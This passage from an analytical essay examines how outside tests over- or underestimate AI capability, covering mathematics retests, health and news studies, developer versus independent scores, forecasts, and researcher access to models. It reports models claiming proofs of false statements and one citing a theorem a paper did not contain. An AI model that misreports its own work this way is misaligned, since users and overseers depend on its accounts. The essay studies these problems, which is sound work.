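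The pipeline's reported accuracy is about 85.7%, but five full solutions earn 35 of 42 marks, or 83.3%. The higher figure would require one more mark, perhaps for partial progress on Problem 6.

Huang and Yang's main evidence is their published proofs, so the strongest support comes from a test that someone else ran. The MathArena team ran Huang and Yang's code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students held after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline, enough for third place among 434 human contestants, compared with a baseline score of 57.7%, which would have placed 92nd. Huang and Yang attribute the lower score to the base model, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena team, describes the baseline as the best of 32 answers. If so, the pipeline's advantage over a single attempt would probably be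 larger.

Google DeepMind (2025) also reported that its system solved five IMO problems perfectly, as graded by the contest's coordinators. The system was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, so its success does not show what Gemini 2.5 Pro could do.

The MathArena team has also reversed results of its own. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the team at first limited models to 20 code runs per problem on Project Euler, a set of mathematical programming puzzles. A user pointed out that this limit was probably holding back open models. When the team raised it to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 did poorly on another test until the team turned on a parameter despite a warning in the code against using it.

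### Unfair comparisons and faulty scoring

In a sentence such as "The dogs that the neighbour near the parks feeds are asleep", "feeds" must agree with "neighbour", and "are" with "dogs". Earlier research had found that language models handled nested sentences like this less reliably than people. Andrew Lampinen (2022) pointed out in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* that the people had received instructions and training, while the models had received neither. The original scores were accurate, but this difference meant they did not support the comparison. When given a short prompt with much less content than the human training, a larger model consistently outperformed the people. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

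*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Some news reports declared that ChatGPT was becoming stupider, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Zou told the magazine that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

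Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that every number in the test was prime. In Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost all of these prime as well, and the June version called almost everything composite. Both versions seemed to be guessing, and the March version scored higher on the original test because its usual guess was "prime".

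Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two retests gave different results for the March version, probably because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. This doesn't show how GPT-4 reached its answers, but it makes the score weak evidence that GPT-4 could test whether a number is prime.

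In another task from the revised paper, models had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in the March version to 35.2% in the June version. Without that request, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. The June version had largely stopped writing out its steps when asked, and the average answer shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. People who relied on the old prompt got worse answers, but the results don't show that GPT-4 had lost the underlying ability.

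Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the programming test. The June version had started adding text around its code, and the test marked an answer wrong if it would not run exactly as written, without checking whether the code inside was correct.

Questions that every model fails need especially careful checking. The MathArena team built Apex from problems that the best models had failed to solve. At a late stage, 24 questions were left, and further checks of the questions and their official solutions cut the number to 12. The other 12 had faults that made them unsolvable for the best models, and without the checks they would have been counted as failures of AI.

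### Results that newer models overtook

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts marked each solution. The best model, DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1, averaged 12.6 of 42 marks, or 30%, while seven of the 11 scored below 5%. The paper concludes that current models are "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning".

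A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 olympiad, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. OpenAI released that model in April, the month after the contest, so the problems may have been in its training data. That is less likely for GPT-5.4, which came out the same month as the contest and scored 95.2%. The two years' scores are not strictly comparable, because AI judges graded the later test and people then reviewed their marks, but that could hardly account for a gap this large. Claude Opus 4.6, another newer model, scored only 47.0%.

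The 2025 scores were a fair measure of what the models did in one attempt, but the conclusion about their capability was probably too strong even then. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% on that olympiad, and within months Huang and Yang's pipeline had used it to solve five problems from a more prestigious contest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* is by a writer who had said in March 2025 that available models such as o3-mini seemed to have much of the "raw material" for the USA problems and that minor improvements could probably enable them to solve those problems.

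Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose even faster. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full set. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. Some of that 66-point gain comes from the tools rather than better models. The starting score was also low by design, because the exam's makers rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer.

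The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%. It is no longer true that AI agents can do almost none of this work, though they still fail at most of these projects.

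### Verdicts that survived

Another finding in *Proof or Bluff?* has held up better than its scores. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have succeeded. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a later test for a similar fault. The MathArena team altered results from recent mathematics papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passed if it pointed out the error or admitted that it had no proof.

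| Model | Score on false statements | Score on the 2026 USA olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.4 could write nearly perfect olympiad proofs but still claimed to prove most of the false statements it was given. When the prompt asked whether a statement was true or false, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 60.7% of the false ones, though it also got 18.7% of the true ones wrong. In another experiment, models could criticise and revise their proofs. Gemini improved from 13.8% to 34.8%, but GLM 5.1 improved only from 12.1% to 12.5%. The tendency to "prove" false statements therefore depends partly on the prompt, but neither change eliminated it.

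Models also failed Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO when it was retested. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored zero on it in Balunovic and colleagues' test, and Huang and Yang's pipeline failed to solve it with either model or with Grok 4. On the Tower of Hanoi, too, a different model failed at about the same puzzle size as the models in Apple's test. Only part of the ChatGPT Health result held up.

### Why the list gives no error rate

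Most of the verdicts here were overturned at least in part, but that is weak evidence of how often outside verdicts are wrong. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 verdicts on AI and 100 of them are wrong. A reversal makes a better story than a confirmation, so other researchers might retest and publicise 30 of the wrong verdicts but only nine of the 900 correct ones. Among the published retests, 77% of the verdicts would be wrong, compared with 10% of all 1,000.

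The bias can also make errors look rarer than they are. If 400 of the verdicts were wrong but companies had withdrawn most of the models, researchers might be able to overturn only a handful.

The people who retest verdicts are not a random group either. Huang and Yang had designed a pipeline, and Glazunov and Brand had built a scaffold, so both pairs had reason to look for tests where their methods would help. A researcher who spends a week on a better prompt and sees no improvement will probably not write a paper about it. The list also leaves out optimistic verdicts that later proved wrong. Estimating the error rate would require retesting a random sample of published verdicts, each on its original model and within a fixed budget.

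| Verdict | What changed | Same model or newer? | What the retest showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 lacks common sense (2020) | Longer prompt, then a newer version | Both | The juice question was solvable with GPT-3, and a newer version handled most of the published failures |
| 23 BIG-Bench tasks are beyond language models (2022) | Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning | Same for PaLM, different for Codex | PaLM beat the average rater on 10 tasks, Codex on 17 |
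| Models do poorly on CyberSecEval 2 (2024) | Reasoning, tools, checks and more attempts | Same | GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one part and from 0.16 to 0.76 on another, or 0.55 without the easy solution |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro is below bronze standard at the IMO (2025) | Repeated checking and correction | Same | Five of six problems solved, eventually without hints |
| Models handle nested grammar less reliably than people | Short prompt to match the human training | Larger model | The model outperformed the people |
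| GPT-4 got worse at mathematics (2023) | Composite numbers added | Same two versions | The prime test had rewarded guessing, but the June version did stop writing out its steps |
| Models are far from olympiad-level proofs (2025) | A year of development | Newer | Best score of 98.2% on the next year's problems |
| Models fail Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Newer models, with tools | Newer | Best score rose from 8% to 74.2% |
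| AI agents can do almost no freelance projects (2025) | A year of development | Newer | Best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% |
| Models claim proofs they do not have (2025) | New test, other prompts, self-correction | Newer | Survived for most models, and GPT-5.5 did much better |
| Models cannot solve Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO | Repeated checking and correction | Same | Survived with all three models in the pipeline |

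## When is the ordinary product the right thing to test, and when do estimates err upward?

The retests that improved the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo used pipelines and scaffolds that few people will run. A student who pastes an olympiad problem into the Gemini app gets one answer at the default settings. To find out what that student receives, a researcher should test the app the way the student uses it. Such a test studies the default set-up itself, so there is no elicitation gap to correct, and adding a better prompt would change what the test measures.

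### Health advice

In February 2026 *Nature Medicine* published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

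The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to play the patients. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants could write to the model however and as often as they liked, unlike in the ChatGPT Health study, which required answers in the form of a letter. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models.

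| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People did much worse with the models than the models did alone. In all three groups, participants named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their final answers and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right action about as often.

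The table shows that, on average, a model mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 points less than when it was given the whole scenario. The rate fell by more than 34 further points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. Participants also had trouble choosing among the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right. The models also made mistakes. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

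Tests without human participants would have missed most of this. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict the results with people either.

The experiment doesn't fully reflect ordinary use, because the participants were not ill and used a chat window built by the researchers instead of the ChatGPT app. The Bean and colleagues project page also goes further than the data when it states that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The control group was better at naming conditions but no better at deciding whether to call an ambulance.

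### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries to test the free versions of four assistants. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) explains that they chose these versions and default settings to reproduce what most users probably see, and argues that accurate news should be available to people who don't pay.

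The broadcasters took 30 questions from their audiences' searches, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and did not try to make them hard. They put the questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They called an issue significant if it could materially affect the quality of the answer, for example by misleading the reader.

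| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

The last column, calculated from the counts in the report's appendix, leaves out misquotations. Gemini looks by far the worst overall but had the lowest rate of significant factual errors. Most of its problems were with sources, and an answer with no direct source counted as a significant issue. Without Gemini, the 45% figure would be about 34%. A headline like "AI gets the news wrong 45% of the time" would therefore be inaccurate, even for these four products in that fortnight.

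The test differed somewhat from ordinary use. Each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which few users would do. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites also lifted the blocks for the test. The organisations that ran the study are campaigning for more control over how AI companies use their journalism.

In the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. Some of that improvement may have come from easier questions. The partners had to agree on the questions further in advance the second time, so fewer questions concerned fast-moving stories, which the assistants handle badly.

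Paying for a better version may not solve the problem. In a separate test of news citations, Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They’re all bad at citing news* found that paid chatbots gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones.

### Research mathematics

For a research mathematician, the ordinary product is the best system available to buy. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI on problems its contributors have solved but not published. After an informal round in February 2026, it set up a formal benchmark and ran every system itself.

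In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) write that they wanted to inform mathematicians and the public about models "in principle available to them", assuming enough funding. They also wanted to publish the prompts, costs and logs. According to Harvard FAS, the project turned down offers to test companies' internal models. Nature reports that the project's access rule excluded Google's Aletheia, a system built for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

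Each system had 24 hours to work on ten problems without human help. In June, a solution passed if expert referees thought it needed no more than minor revisions. The October round used new problems and penalised wrong answers, and a solution passed if its average correctness score was at least 0.5.

| System | Solved in June | Cost in June | Solved in October | Cost in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
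| ProofCouncil, an academic scaffold | 7 | $3,186 | 9 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 | $117 | 7 | $36 |
| MerLean, an academic scaffold | – | – | 4 | – |
| Siege, Anthropic's scaffold | – | – | 3 | – |
| Humanize, using the open-weight Kimi K3 | – | – | 0 | About $2,000 |

The October figures come from First Proof (2026) and *From Solvers to Research* (2026). The June scores follow from First Proof's statement that both systems solved two more problems in October than in June. At the time, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave ranges of six to seven and four to five, because some solutions were close to the pass mark. The problems and the scoring changed between rounds, so the rise is only rough evidence of progress.

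A weaker public set-up would have given a very different impression in the spring. The contributors first tried their problems on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. None solved any of the ten problems that First Proof used in June. A month later, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five of them. The comparison exaggerates the Pro version's advantage, since the organisers were looking for problems that the other models could not solve easily.

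Scaffolds did not always help. In October, MerLean solved four problems using GPT-6 Astra, while Astra alone solved seven. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol as MerLean's other model, which may explain part of the difference. The referees judged Kimi K3 generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025. The best open-weight models may therefore lag on this kind of work by much more than the four months Epoch AI measured across general benchmarks.

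The referees noted that the AI solutions tended to treat routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hard ones. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro "proved" one statement by citing an earlier paper for an equivalent theorem that the paper did not contain. Mathematicians who use these systems have to find such faults, and a count of solved problems does not include that work.

### What follows from each study?

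| | The product or system | The people using it | The limit of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford health study | Little, because participants used a custom chat window | How UK adults did with three 2024 models in acted scenarios | Nothing about the best possible result |
| EBU and BBC | How often four free assistants had faults on 30 news questions in mid-2025 | Little, because journalists rated the answers and no readers took part | Nothing about the best possible result |
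| First Proof | How named public systems did in one run on short unpublished proofs | Little, because no mathematician worked with the systems | A minimum for what AI could do on such problems |

Critics of studies like these often object that the models were old by publication. Axios reports that the journalist Kevin Roose made this point about the Oxford study. The study's data collection ended in October 2024, and by February 2026 OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2.

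The reply is strongest for the choice of action, which the models got right only 56.3% of the time even when tested alone. It is weaker for naming conditions, which the models already did in 94.9% of cases, so more medical knowledge could add only about five points. A newer model might still get better results with people by asking more questions or explaining its main suggestion more clearly. Bean and colleagues accept that their results are only a lower bound on performance, and say it is unclear whether gains from newer models would reach users. Finding out would require another trial with people.

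The news study had a shorter delay. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the free default before the EBU published the results in October 2025, but Gemini's default was still the version tested. The study's 45% figure has stayed in use longer than the products. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing it in July 2026.

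First Proof shows that careful testing with human experts does not have to be slow. It published both formal rounds within two weeks of starting the tests.

### Developers' scores against independent scores

Testing an ordinary product can make AI look weaker than it is if readers take the result as the limit of what AI can do. Companies are tempted to make AI look stronger than it is, because a high score helps sell a model.

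Epoch AI checked for inflated scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by comparing published scores with its own results for eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
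| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and they average less than one point. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that the company had endorsed. The comparison rules out large exaggerations on this benchmark but could not have detected small ones, because a gap for any one model had to be about four to six points to be significant.

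The gap was much larger for OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath. The company's highest announced score was about 25%, but Epoch AI measured around 10%, possibly because OpenAI had used a stronger set-up or different problems.

Both results make sense if the main risk is a favourable choice of settings. GPQA Diamond has short questions with four possible answers, so a scaffold can add little. Extra computation can help much more on a FrontierMath problem. OpenAI's 25% may be a fair estimate of capability if it was reached at a cost that some customers would pay, but it overstated what o3's users got by about 15 points.

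### Other ways to get a score that is too high

An independent test does not correct an inflated score if the questions were in the model's training data, because the developer and the outside tester will get the same result. Epoch AI's GPQA comparison therefore cannot detect this kind of inflation. Suppose a model can solve half of the questions it has not seen, but has memorised the answers to 20% of the benchmark. It will score 60%, which is the memorised 20% plus half of the remaining 80%.

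First Proof guards against it by using unpublished proofs and asking contributors not to discuss their problems with an AI system unless the terms bar the company from keeping the text. Even so, a new problem can resemble an old one. In June, three systems solved a problem about folded strips by adapting a proof that the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, had published for a related question. One copied parts of the argument almost line by line without citing the paper. Finding and adapting the right proof was useful work, but it is weaker evidence of original mathematics than the number of solved problems suggests.

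Leaderboards, which rank models by score, can also bias estimates upward if companies can enter several versions of a model and publicise only the best. Luck then raises the winning score, as it does when a tester reports the best of several configurations. With ten equally good versions and a standard error of three points, the winner's score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Readers who see only the winning entry cannot correct for this.

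Companies can also choose which answers to submit. Before the formal benchmark, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* described how the company approached the informal round in February. Staff sometimes suggested retrying promising strategies and asked for clearer proofs after experts commented. For some problems, they submitted the best of a few attempts. OpenAI disclosed this and said the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation.

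The entries in that round together solved at least six of the ten problems, according to Harvard Department of Mathematics' *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. But when the organisers tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think themselves, the models offered proofs of all ten and only two were correct, The Sociable reports. The difference reflects stronger unreleased models as well as human help and selection, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

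A demonstration can be genuine and still give little idea of how often a model fails. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematics problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) compares that number with the roughly 4,000 problems the model tried, which means it got a result on about 9% of them. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems tried. The company had given a success rate of 45% in an earlier announcement.

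Solving even 6% of a list of major open problems is extraordinary, and Leech and colleagues think at least three of the results are of Fields Medal standard. The failures also matter to anyone who wants to know what to expect from the model, because a mathematician who tried it on one similar problem would probably get nothing and might wrongly conclude that the reports were exaggerated.

Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them would make the cost per result about 11 times higher. This is hard to check because OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the problems.

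### Have estimates been too high or too low?

Forecasts give the clearest evidence of which way estimates generally err, because they can later be checked against what happened. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

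| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
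| Famous unsolved mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Todd gave such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most but still far too low.

Not every forecast was too low. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right. The scenario *AI 2027* described very rapid progress, and events have moved 70–90% as fast. Todd, who argued publicly in 2025 that progress would be fast, chose which forecasts to discuss.

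*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a smaller tally by AI Forecast Ledger, found that only one of five settled predictions had come true by September. This doesn't contradict Todd, because the tally collects "the loudest public predictions", including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold predictions with short deadlines are the most likely to miss them, so the result fits Todd's finding about company leaders and is weak evidence about everyone else.

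Low forecasts do not prove that people had tested AI badly. A forecast combines an estimate of what AI can do today with an estimate of how fast it will improve, and either can be wrong:

forecast error = error about today's level + (error about yearly progress × years ahead)

Suppose the best model scores 150 on some scale, and a forecaster knows this but expects the top score to rise by 8 points a year. If it rises by 14 a year instead, the forecast will be 9 points too low after 18 months, even though the forecaster made no testing error. Another forecaster might judge AI from an old free chatbot, start from 141 and predict the pace correctly. That forecast would also be 9 points too low, but entirely because of poor testing.

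Todd's own explanation is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so Todd often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can come shortly before very large ones.

The public and the superforecasters may have had other reasons for their low forecasts, including experience with weak versions of AI. A survey could test this by asking people what the best current models score and what scores they expect in a year. If the people with the lowest forecasts also gave the lowest estimates of current scores, poor knowledge of current systems would probably be part of the cause.

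## What access and reporting would make outside estimates more accurate?

People may underestimate current AI because they tested a weak version, or because they read a study that didn't say which version it tested. Better access would allow stronger tests, and better reporting would help readers judge existing ones. Researchers have published detailed proposals for both, but companies still decide most of what outsiders can do with their models.

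### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an option between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model private. Users run the model on the developer's computers without getting the information they would need to copy or alter it. Publishing the weights lets anyone study the model, but the developer cannot take them back if somebody finds a harmful use. Keeping the model private avoids this risk but rules out independent testing.

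This requires two kinds of control. *Use controls* determine who may use the model and for what. *Modification and reproduction controls* prevent users from getting around those limits, for instance by retraining the model. OpenAI's API for GPT-3 was an early example. Shevlane wrote mainly about preventing harm, but a developer can also use such a system to give trusted researchers more access than ordinary customers.

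For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published studies and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access they need. One interviewee wanted to study variable binding, which means keeping track of which value belongs to which name. The best open models couldn't do it reliably, and the interviewee had too little access to the models that could. Access problems like this are easy to overlook because the study is never carried out, so there is no failed test to notice.

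Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies offer a "research API" with stable model versions, fine-tuning, clear information about each model, and related models of different sizes. The API would also show the probability the model gives to each possible next token.

### What would each kind of access fix?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes many of the options in this table.

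| Access | Error it would reduce | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rate limits and free credits | Too few attempts, small budgets, switches to a smaller model | The tester may still use a poor prompt or scaffold |
| Fixed model versions | The model changes during a test or disappears before a retest | A fixed version gets old |
| Visible reasoning | A refusal, misreading or exhausted budget looks like inability | The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer |
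| Versions without refusals | Refusals count as failures | The score no longer describes the product |
| Fine-tuning | The model has the ability but ignores the format or misuses its tools | The extra training may teach the ability |
| Token probabilities | Chance results from small samples | They help little when the model reasons before answering |
| Weights and internal activity | No prompt brings out an ability, or a hosting company serves a faulty copy | The work requires expertise and expensive hardware |
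| Access before release | Outsiders can test only older models | Only invited testers benefit |

Credits would help most with short tasks, since even $1,000 would buy only about two attempts at a three-hour technical task with GPT-6 Astra.

In the earlier example of 100 security questions, testing a version trained without refusals would replace the range of 56% to 86% with a single score.

Access to token probabilities can reduce the need for repeated sampling. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of choosing the right letter on a multiple-choice question. A tester who sees only the answers needs about 100 requests to estimate that chance to within 9 percentage points. With token probabilities, the tester can read the chance from one request, provided the model gives the letter immediately. If the model reasons first, the probabilities can differ between runs, so the tester still needs repeated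 samples.

Some of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees considered fine-tuning important because some abilities appear only after it, but the results are harder to interpret than those from the original model. If a few examples are enough to make a model use its tools properly, it probably had most of the ability already. When a model has been trained on thousands of worked solutions, the tester may be measuring what it learned from them. A report should therefore give the amount and content of any fine-tuning data.

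Better access can also correct estimates that are too high. An evaluator who can search the training data can check whether it contained the test questions, which extra attempts at the test would not reveal.

### Do testers need to see inside the model?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who sees only a model's inputs and outputs (*black-box* access) can find faults but can't rule them out. There are too many possible inputs to try, so the result depends on which ones the auditor chooses. The auditor also can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it.

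*White-box* access lets an auditor examine and change a model's internal workings. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor could collect conversations in which the model doesn't do this, but it might still do it in the next one. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model won't flatter users this way.

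The same approach might one day help evaluators support a claim that a model cannot do something, without having to try endless prompts. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that current methods are imperfect, and one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees was fairly confident in 2023 that no research on models' internal workings was advanced enough to support confident claims about safety.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum necessary. Black-box tests show how the system behaves, work on any type of model and carry lower risks than deeper access. This position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is not sufficient.

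Black-box access with a good budget would probably fix most of the errors measured so far in public estimates of capability. Naptime and the pipeline that solved five olympiad problems both worked without access to the models' weights. Bucknall and Trager found that many current evaluations need only the ability to send large numbers of prompts, preferably with fine-tuning. Internal access matters more for safety guarantees, where one missed ability could be dangerous.

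Testers should list exactly what they could do with the model, because the usual labels for access are ambiguous. For example, Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as *grey-box* access, meaning limited access to a model's internals, but Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning beyond ordinary grey-box access in their table.

### Legal protection for testers

Testing a model for dangerous abilities may break a company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Some researchers also feared lawsuits. These risks can distort the published evidence, because people who depend on their accounts may choose safer topics or keep their findings private.

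Longpre and colleagues propose two protections. A *legal safe harbor* would commit companies not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws. A *technical safe harbor* would protect these researchers' accounts from suspension. Companies could let universities or nonprofits decide which researchers qualify, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

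They consider companies' own research access programmes a poor substitute. Those programmes were underfunded, and applicants without connections at a company sometimes got no reply. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they do not show how common the problems were. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommends safe harbors, along with an independently run access programme set up by policymakers.

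A safe harbor protects the researcher without changing what the model will answer, so a tester would still get refusals.

### Official testing

Government institutes can test some models that the public cannot use. Anthropic gave the UK's AISI two versions of Mythos Preview from different points in its development. The newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, according to McFadyen and colleagues. Because both versions share a name, "Mythos Preview" alone does not identify which one produced a result. AISI published its findings, so outsiders could learn something about a model they could not test.

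In mid-2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring what frontier models can do. The results may guide officials, but journalists and academics will not be able to use them to improve their own estimates unless the government releases a summary.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British security think tank RUSI, distinguishes access for governments, for independent evaluators and for cybersecurity researchers. An academic who wants to know how well AI drafts contracts or teaches algebra fits none of these groups and mostly has to rely on commercial products.

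Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code does not specify what level of model access is appropriate, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels and match them to phrases in the Code based on their own interpretation.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit | Phrase in the Code |
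|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Some internals | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | Full internals | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the results | "more innovative" |

The Code asks for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but some evaluators have had far less. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Testers often had to share a single connection with a usage cap, so they could not run large tests before release.

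A longer test also gives the developer more time to change the model. If training continues during those 20 days, the evaluators may finish with an accurate report on a version that nobody will use.

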